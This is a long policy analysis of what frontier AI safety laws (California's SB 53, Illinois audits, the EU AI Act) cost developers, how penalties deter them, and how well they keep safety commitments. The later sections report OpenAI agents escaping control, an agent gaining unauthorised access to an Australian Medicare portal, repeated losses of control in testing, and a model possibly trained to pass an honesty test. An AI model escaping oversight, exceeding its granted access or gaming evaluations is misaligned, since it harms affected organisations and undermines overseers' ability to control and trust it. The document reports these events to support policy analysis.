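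Managers do respond to penalties when they are given the figures. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* reports that environmental managers at businesses under the US Clean Water Act, when presented with hypothetical choices, responded as strongly to an increase in the likelihood of a fine as to an increase in its size. These results may differ from the telephone survey's because few managers look up such figures in their daily work, or because people answer hypothetical questions more rationally than they act.

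Inspections may get more attention than fines. Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, reports that 38% of companies in one survey had made changes over three years because they heard about its inspections, and 14% because they heard about penalties against other firms. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (*Motivating Management*, 2005) interviewed managers in the chemical and electroplating industries and similarly found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than particular penalties. Small and medium-sized firms worried much more about deterrence of any kind than large firms did.

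This last finding is discouraging for AI regulation, since the state laws put their heaviest duties on large developers. But there are so few frontier developers that all of them would almost certainly hear of a penalty against one. Their managers are more likely to misjudge the chance of being caught, because regulators don't routinely inspect developers.

### What inspections do to safety and jobs

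Companies often expect inspections to cost them more than they gain. Testing whether they are right is difficult because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had accidents, and accident rates usually fall after an unusually bad year anyway. California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, avoided part of this problem between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that Cal/OSHA had not chosen.

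Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that injuries at inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26%. The reduction in injuries seemed to last at least five years. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect on employment was a 2.7% increase (95% confidence interval −0.5% to 5.8%), so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The interval for sales was much wider, from −8.4% to 8.8%, so the study could have missed a substantial fall.

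The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw and had to find similar ones themselves. The US Department of Labor's review therefore rates the evidence "moderate". The same three researchers later ran a much larger study of federal inspections, with 13,251 workplaces and a true lottery. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by only 3%, or about 4% at the workplaces that inspectors actually visited. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The study again found no significant effect on business. The federal programme was different, and the study counted only injuries that kept people off work, but the results still suggest that 9.4% is an optimistic estimate of what inspections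 achieve elsewhere.

Neither study asked managers what they had expected. But if inspections reduce injury costs without harming the business, some firms had probably been overlooking cheap ways to improve safety. That would fit Cyert and March's theory better than the assumption that firms calculate costs and benefits perfectly. The researchers did not measure what each firm spent on improvements, so some of the improvements may have cost more than they saved.

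A similar study of frontier AI would be hard to run. Workplace injuries are common enough to measure, but catastrophic AI accidents should be very rare, so researchers would have to track something else, such as how many known weaknesses a developer fixes. The Illinois audits will also cover every large developer subject to the law, leaving no comparable unaudited group.

### Predicted and actual compliance costs

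Forecasts of what a rule will cost are often too high, though unexpectedly cheap compliance is not always the reason. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with later assessments. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

The total cost depends on how much companies do and how much each unit of work costs, and forecasters can be wrong about either. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to install a $1 million filter each, for a total of $100 million. If only 70 install one, the total is $70 million, even though the forecast for each filter was right. If a new design then reduces the price to $800,000, the total falls to $56 million.

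Both kinds of error occurred. Many overestimates arose because rules reduced pollution less than forecasters expected, partly due to incomplete compliance, so the public also benefited less than forecast. Harrington and colleagues found that unforeseen innovation was an important reason for overestimates of the cost per unit, especially under rules that gave companies a financial incentive and let them choose the method.

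Forecasters can overestimate costs more often than they underestimate them without being biased. If a rule costs $8 million in four cases out of five and $18 million in the fifth, its average cost is $10 million. A forecaster who predicts $10 million every time will be right on average but too high in 80% of cases. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs in a later set of 34 comparisons, and a similar tendency to overestimate benefits.

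These studies mostly concern regulators' forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence of what companies expected. They do suggest checking whether a cost forecast for an AI safety rule assumes that every developer will do all the required work, and whether it allows for testing to become cheaper. Researchers could use the Illinois audits to measure companies' expectations directly, by asking each developer in 2027 what it expects its first audit to cost and then comparing the answer with the bill. Confidential answers would be more useful than figures from a lobbying campaign.

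## What compliance, delay and penalties cost

Most published estimates of what AI rules cost companies concern specialised software. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost for a "high-risk" system (such as a program that ranks job applicants) priced at about €170,000. It expected the rules to add €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying compliance, or 5% to 9% of the price in total. The researchers the Commission had hired, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, estimated about €29,000, or 17%, for a company with none of the required measures in place. Such a company might also need a quality management system, a set of procedures for keeping products up to standard, which would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

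The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the researchers' figures to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The researchers objected that it had treated their worst case as typical. Much of the dispute was about how much companies would have done without the law, which also matters for SB 53. The main developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so SB 53's cost is only that of the extra work it requires. The Commission's figures predate the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

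American legislative analyses help even less. In California and New York, a bill's fiscal analysis estimates what the bill would cost the government, but not what developers would spend on lawyers and engineers or how much time they would lose.

Suppose a large developer employs 20 people full-time to write its frameworks, reports and risk summaries, at $1 million each a year including shares and overheads. That would cost $20 million a year, which is an invented figure and probably an overestimate. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, so 20 people would be about 0.4% of its staff.

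Automated tests are cheap to run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues tested nine AI models on nine sets of tasks, 21,730 runs in all, for about $40,000. That figure excludes the work of designing the tasks, which measured usefulness rather than danger. Tests for dangerous abilities cost more because virologists or security specialists have to write the tasks and judge the answers.

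Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, so they have no price yet, but financial audits offer a rough comparison. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that the median listed company worth more than $1 billion paid its auditors $0.13 per $100 of revenue. At that rate, a developer with $50 billion of yearly revenue would pay $65 million. This is almost certainly too high, because audit fees rise more slowly than revenue, but even $65 million is a small fraction of such a company's weekly revenue. If a rule is expensive for a frontier developer, it is probably because the rule delays a release or restricts what the company can do with a model.

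### What developers spend on safety

Compliance is only one part of safety work, and developers disclose little about what they spend on the rest. Accounting rules don't require them to report safety spending separately, and it is hard to distinguish from spending on improving the product. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would give 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that share. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI has also announced a shift of 5 to 10% of its compute to safety.

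CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. For a company with those costs, a shift of 5 to 10% would be between $0.9 billion and $1.9 billion over nine months, far more than any plausible bill for paperwork. But the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of, how much compute safety work had before, and how long the shift lasts. If it covers only the chips used for research, and not those that serve customers, the sum is much smaller.

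Data on safety staff are just as incomplete. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's group working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. This is one person's count, and it omits the engineers who build filters and investigate misuse.

### Anthropic's prospectus

An American company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and its later amendments contained much better figures than the company had previously published.

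Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but it made operating losses of $693 million and $567 million in those periods (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and on $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme. Chips are therefore scarce enough for Anthropic to pay extra for them, and a chip can't serve customers while it runs safety tests.

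**New models.** *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) points out that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Delaying a model would cost the company less than 80% of its revenue, because most customers would keep using the previous model for a few more weeks. But they could also leave quickly. *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that 83% of revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay according to use. If these customers prefer a rival's new model, they can move their work there without waiting for a subscription to end.

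**Internal use.** Anthropic also benefits from using a model internally before selling it. Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Financial Express. Unlike a delay to the public release, a limit on internal use would remove this benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a bet on AI that speeds up its own development, with Anthropic claiming that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If managers believe that, they will resist limits on internal use more strongly than they resist a few weeks' delay before a launch. The filing doesn't estimate the benefit in dollars. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to over $6.6 million in a year, mostly because customers bought more, and there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from Claude's work inside the company.

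Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*). It also warned that models might develop too fast for adequate safeguards, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Some dangers may be discovered only after release, and Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic, *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's position on safety could itself provoke "disproportionate regulatory action".

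Securities law strongly influences how a company writes such warnings. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the prospectus contains an important false statement or omits an important fact, and the company has very few defences. American law's protection for listed companies' forecasts doesn't cover a first sale of shares. Because leaving out a warning could cost billions and adding one costs almost nothing, lawyers include every danger that a plaintiff might later accuse the company of hiding. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says that long lists of risks are common.

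The State of AI, a news site, stresses the same liability but concludes that Anthropic risked little by talking about catastrophe until it had to make the claim in a legal document. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. Both views can be right. The warnings are decent evidence of which losses Anthropic's managers and lawyers consider possible, but poor evidence of how likely they consider each one. The revenue figures are more reliable, although nobody has audited the ones for 2026.

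### When breaking a rule pays

For a company that cares only about money, breaking a rule in order to release a model earlier pays when

gain from earlier release > chance of being caught × (fine + other losses if caught)

At Anthropic's first-half revenue rate of about $90 million a day, California's maximum fine of $1 million equals 16 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover equals about 11 days of revenue.

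These comparisons date quickly. Anthropic took in $184 million a day in the third quarter, so the $1 million fine fell to 8 minutes of revenue. The EU calculates its limit on fines from turnover in the preceding financial year, and Anthropic's 2025 revenue was probably around $4.5 billion, judging by its figures for the past twelve months. The largest fine the Commission could have imposed in autumn 2026 was therefore about $135 million, less than one day of Anthropic's revenue at the time. The limit catches up with revenue when growth slows or the case takes a year or two.

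The gain from releasing a model earlier is much smaller than the revenue over the same period, because most of that revenue would have come in anyway from the older model, and serving customers uses expensive chips. If a new model raised Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 10%, and 40% of the extra revenue were left after the cost of serving customers (both percentages are assumptions), each day of earlier release would be worth about $7.4 million, and two weeks about $100 million. Revenue over the same two weeks is $2.6 billion, about 25 times the gain.

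With a gain of $100 million and a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine and other losses must add up to $1 billion before breaking the rule stops paying:

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 10% chance | Other losses needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $0.1 million | $999 million |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $0.3 million | $997 million |
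| EU, on turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $150 million | None |

Anthropic's turnover for 2026 would be roughly $50 billion if the fourth quarter matched the third. At that size, the EU's fine is enough by itself to offset the gain from releasing earlier once the chance of being caught reaches about 7%, if the Commission is willing to impose the maximum. In the United States, a $1 million fine would offset only the gain from releasing about three hours earlier, even if the fine were certain. A state could count several violations in one case, but it would need a hundred, with certain detection, to reach $100 million.

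The chance of being caught also varies between duties. A developer that launches a model without a transparency report will be found out the same day, but one that publishes the report and skips an internal test may never be found out unless an employee speaks up. A single detection rate hides that variation. A company that acted on this difference would keep its documents in order and cut back on the work behind them.

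The cost of a delay also depends on how fast the company is growing. Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, calculated that Anthropic's revenue grew by 88% month over month in February 2026 but by only 4% in September, according to the Irish Times. If delaying a model by two weeks had delayed all revenue growth by two weeks, daily revenue would have been about 25% lower at February's growth rate and about 2% lower at September's. This exaggerates the effect of one delayed model, because growth has other causes. Still, managers who formed their view of delay in February could easily overestimate its cost in September.

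A company that rushes out a model may also lose some of the supposed gain if rivals soon cut their prices. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

### Losses beyond the fine

A million-dollar fine can't deter a company of this size, so any deterrent effect of the American laws has to come from the other losses.

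**Customers.** Two customers supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to the New Republic. If they pay equal amounts, and 40% of that is left after the cost of serving them, losing one for four and a half months would cost about $1 billion, as much as the example requires. But a safety violation might not drive them away. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues, used share prices to estimate that financial fraud did more than seven times as much damage to a company's reputation as all the legal penalties combined. Their 2005 study of environmental violations found that share value fell by about as much as the legal penalties alone, with no sign of extra damage to reputation. The usual explanation is that fraud hurts the people a company does business with, while pollution hurts strangers. A leak of customers' data would be like fraud,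 but skipping a test for biological weapons risk is closer to pollution, so its effect on sales could be small unless something went wrong.

A developer can also lose customers by being careful. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a national security risk, which Anthropic is fighting in court. The company told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

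**Staff.** Developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, so a reputation that attracts them is worth money. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had joined because of its reputation for safety, according to the State of AI. It is unknown how many researchers would leave over a violation, and those with valuable shares have a strong reason to stay.

**Lawsuits.** Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is 1,500 times the maximum fine under SB 53, and the claim rested on ordinary copyright law. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is now suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. This second case is much harder to win, because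 the authors in the copyright case could point to specific books and to damages set by law for each one. A violation of safety law might matter most as evidence in a lawsuit like the second one after an accident.

If the EU supplied a fifth of Anthropic's revenue (a hypothetical share), a one-month EU ban on its main model would cost the company about $1.1 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. On paper, the Commission could impose such a ban through its power to recall models.

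Anthropic warned investors that an accident involving any frontier model, even another company's, could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", Boston 25 News reports. The prospect of harsher law gives an individual developer only a weak reason to comply. The developer would be subject to any such law that followed a rival's accident, even if its own record were perfect, and every competitor would share the consequences of its own accidents.

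Accidents need a separate term in the calculation, because they cost the company money whether or not a regulator notices the violation:

gain from earlier release > chance of being caught × (fine + other losses if caught) + added chance of an accident × the company's loss from it

Suppose an accident would cost Anthropic $50 billion, or 2.5% of its roughly $2 trillion market value on its first day of trading. If skipping a test adds one chance in 500 of such an accident, the expected loss is $100 million, which cancels the gain in the example. If it adds one chance in 5,000, the expected loss is $10 million, and releasing early looks profitable. Nobody can measure probabilities this small for a new model, so two honest managers could reach opposite decisions even if neither considered the fine.

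The owners' losses also stop at the value of the company, because shareholders aren't liable for more. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. An accident that did $10 trillion of damage would cost Anthropic's owners no more than one that did $2 trillion. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. For the worst dangers, then, even a company that calculates perfectly will spend less on safety than is best for the public.

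Going public adds the reaction of investors, which is harder to predict. A fall of only 0.05% in a $2 trillion company wipes out $1 billion, so investors could easily supply the missing deterrent if they disliked a violation. They could also punish a delay. Anthropic's founders are partly protected from that pressure, because a company they own has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, as Nolan reports, so it can afford a delay of several weeks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei promised after the share sale to take as long as necessary to be confident that models are safe. But Anthropic has also signed contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power, and $69.8 billion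 of that falls due within a year. It can use idle chips for research during a delay, but it needs sales to pay for them.

### Fixed costs and smaller companies

Opponents of safety rules often argue that they favour large companies, because a small developer spends about as much as a large one on writing a framework. The arithmetic partly supports this. The hypothetical $20 million compliance budget would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion a year, and 4% for one with $500 million.

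Other kinds of regulation have been harder on small companies than on large ones. In the Government Accountability Office's figures, the median company worth $75 million or less paid $1.14 for audits per $100 of revenue, almost nine times the rate for companies worth more than $1 billion. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied the companies that supply websites with advertising and analytics tools after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Websites dropped 15% of these suppliers for EU visitors within a week but tended to keep the biggest ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

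The AI laws differ from these examples because they exempt most small companies. At about $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, a training run at the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations costs roughly $100 million. Paying for that run is a much higher barrier than paying to comply. A company with just over $500 million in yearly revenue has the most reason to complain, because it takes on the full set of duties while rivals just below that line do not.

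Compliance may also get cheaper for later developers. The first developer to design a good test for biological dangers has to pay experts, but others can then copy whatever it publishes. A small developer that releases one model a year also needs fewer reports than a large one that releases ten. A delay costs a large company more money per week, but it could bankrupt a start-up that depends on one launch to raise its next round of funding.

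Penalties give large developers their clearest advantage. As a share of revenue, California's maximum fine is a hundred times larger for a developer with $500 million a year than for one with $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine is a percentage of revenue, which avoids this disparity for all but the smallest developers, whose limit is €15 million.

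## Audits of promises and legal disclosures

Published documents are the easiest part of a developer's safety work to check, because anyone can compare them with the company's promises or the law's requirements. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have scored developers this way, nearly always on voluntary commitments. The record under SB 53 is shorter and consists mostly of arguments about documents, plus one lawsuit that relies on older laws.

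### The White House promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test their models for dangers, protect the weights from theft, and report publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the promises into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its model to find weaknesses. Two researchers separately scored every company on every item, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored 13%, and the other nine companies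 scored between 37% and 53%. The average was 53%.

Companies did worst on protecting weights. Eleven of the 16 got zero, none got full marks, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which doesn't fit its other figures. Even if all five companies with any points had matched the best score of 66.7%, the average would be only 20.8%.)

The study's main weakness is that it gave a company that kept a safeguard private the same score as one that had none. Only one of the eight promises committed companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret.

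Companies earned other points easily. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that generate either. All 16 got a point for belonging to the same government consortium. The items also left a lot to interpretation. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the scores before discussion, but two people answering yes or no by coin flip would agree on about 50%.

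The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything, because a company can get a perfect score by promising only what it already does. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to what they promised.

### The Seoul promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Twenty companies eventually signed these commitments. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks it found on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing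 practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%.

SaferAI published ratings by company in July 2025, with Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. The ratings measure the quality of written frameworks against a standard that the companies never agreed to meet. A developer's score therefore doesn't show whether it kept its Seoul promise or followed its own framework.

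Checking whether companies follow their frameworks requires more detailed work on each release. The Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger oversight of AI companies, records its checks on a public tracker. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the project's main findings up to early 2026.

xAI published a draft full of placeholders by the deadline and a fuller framework six months late, in August 2025. The new framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a programming model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. This might mean that the limit made xAI train for honesty, or that xAI trained for the test. A single published score can't distinguish the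 two.

Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model, and that users had it for seven days before Google published a safety document about it. This is plausible, but only Google knows which model Deep Think was running on. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*,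 had already reported concerns that Google DeepMind was failing its commitments through a new way of releasing models.

The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases can't show how often companies keep their word.

### Two indices over time

The White House study gives one score for one moment. Two other projects have scored some of the same companies repeatedly.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a group centred on Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 for disclosing facts about a model, including its training data, computing power, risks and use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in the December 2025 edition, which covers 13 companies. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Rishi Bommasani, a member of the group, told CalMatters (2025) that only three of the 13 regularly report incidents. The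 index's main weakness as a measure of safety is that many of the points are for disclosures that have little to do with it, such as naming data sources, and releasing a dangerous model doesn't lower a company's score.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that might become smarter than people. These grades come closer to measuring safety itself, but they depend on the experts' judgement. The experts have no fixed rule for turning evidence into grades, so grades from different panels may not be comparable.

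| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 | Transparency index 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Safety index, December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 36 | 51 | 46 | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 48 | 49 | 35 | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 40 | 47 | 41 | D+ | C− | C |
| Meta | 67% | 54 | 60 | 31 | F | D | D |
| Amazon | 67% | 12 | 41 | 39 | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
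| xAI | Did not sign | Not scored | Not scored | 14 | D− | D | D |

The five companies with scores in all three years averaged 38 for transparency in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, because the researchers changed the items for 2025. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is probably too large to be explained by the harder test alone.

The safety grades rose over much the same period. Both trends could be real, because a developer can write a better safety framework and hire more testers while telling the public less about its data. But because the indexes give different results, a company or its critics can usually find one that supports their case. For example, OpenAI had the best score for keeping its White House promises and, a year later, a below-average score for transparency.

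Both indices published these scores before SB 53 took effect. The scores can serve as a baseline for measuring changes under the law if someone scores the same companies again on the same items.

### Frameworks and transparency reports under SB 53

SB 53 sets no standards for the disclosures it requires, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) pointed out before the final vote. In the law's first year, at least two developers responded by writing a separate document for the regulator.

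Anthropic already had a detailed policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. By Gallagher's reading, the compliance document is much thinner and defines levels of risk without tying any of them to a binding safeguard, so the promises with the most content are the ones the state can't enforce. (Anthropic weakened the voluntary policy too, in February 2026.)

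OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. It chose the day the Illinois House passed the state's safety bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and designed the document to match the laws of all three states.

A company may have an innocent reason for keeping two documents. If it must answer to several states and the EU, it may want one text that follows the wording of the laws and another that its engineers can use. But a second document also lets the company keep its legal exposure small, which a penalty for breaking its own promises encourages it to do. Having two documents also makes decoupling easier, because the text that outsiders check is no longer the one staff work from.

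The arrangement has already caused a dispute about transparency reports. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI is supposed to rate each new model from one to three in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had published no such ratings for GPT-5.6, its earlier preview version, or GPT-6 Astra. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), which relays an account in Fortune, reports OpenAI's response that it complies with the law, that it still assesses the most serious risks under the Preparedness Framework, and that the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit the rules.

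However, the Midas Project notes that the Preparedness Framework has no separate rating for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had demonstrated in July. OpenAI may have rated its models without publishing the ratings, which outsiders can't check without its internal records. If so, it could have followed its framework, and the question would be whether its transparency reports summarised the assessments as SB 53 requires.

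In a November 2026 report, Singer and colleagues still listed how detailed frameworks should be among the choices that California has to make. Few people have the expertise to make these choices, and those who do move between employers. One of the report's writers has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

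The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project argued that this classification obliged OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The Midas Project concluded that the release broke the law, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework.

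OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that were both highly capable in cybersecurity and able to work on their own over long periods. It told Fortune that it had found no such autonomy in the model, based on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, read the framework and found it unambiguous.

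Even if OpenAI's reading is an honest account of what the company meant, it has another problem. Gallagher notes that OpenAI acknowledges it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If a safeguard applies only above a threshold that nobody can measure well, the company has to use its own judgement to decide when it applies. The case therefore depends on who interprets a framework when its author and its readers disagree. Under SB 53, a court does so, and only if the attorney general decides to sue.

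No public enforcement action has followed over GPT-5.3-Codex. California's lawsuit of 16 November concerns the Hugging Face attack instead, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The lack of enforcement does not show that OpenAI complied, because the attorney general may think the case is weak, consider the penalty too small to justify the effort, or be investigating in private.

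### Incident reports and the Australian portal

Incident reports should be SB 53's most useful product, because they cover what went wrong rather than what a company plans to do. The public has seen almost nothing of them so far. In early 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. The state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use are confidential.

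The incident reports that developers do file under SB 53 may contain little. LawAI, a legal research group, points out in proposed amendments published with *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that a developer need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a follow-up. A developer also decides which internal assessments to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

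The law may not cover the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of an incident is narrow, and its reporting duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Public information doesn't show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible was that large. The stronger law that OpenAI requested in August would cover serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 has since called for a definition that covers this kind of loss of control.

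In a less well-known incident in June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. LawAI lists this breach among those that came to light after the more recent Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI announced on 21 July, so the public learned of it at least three weeks after it happened.

This delay does not prove that OpenAI broke a deadline. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but doesn't define "discover". If OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach in June, the 15 days had not started then. The law probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report a breach that injured nobody anyway. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian incident to the EU's AI Office.

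If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, a careless developer gets more time than a watchful one. LawAI therefore proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. California accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, in the words of The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The difference matters under such a deadline because a developer that missed the signs may not have discovered the incident, in which case its time to report would not have started.

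Investigators have had trouble getting information too. The attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The attorney general's office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and has not answered detailed questions about those cases. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. No court has yet tested either account.

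Employees could fill some of the gap, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group that its whistleblower provisions protect.

### Whether legal duties changed disclosure

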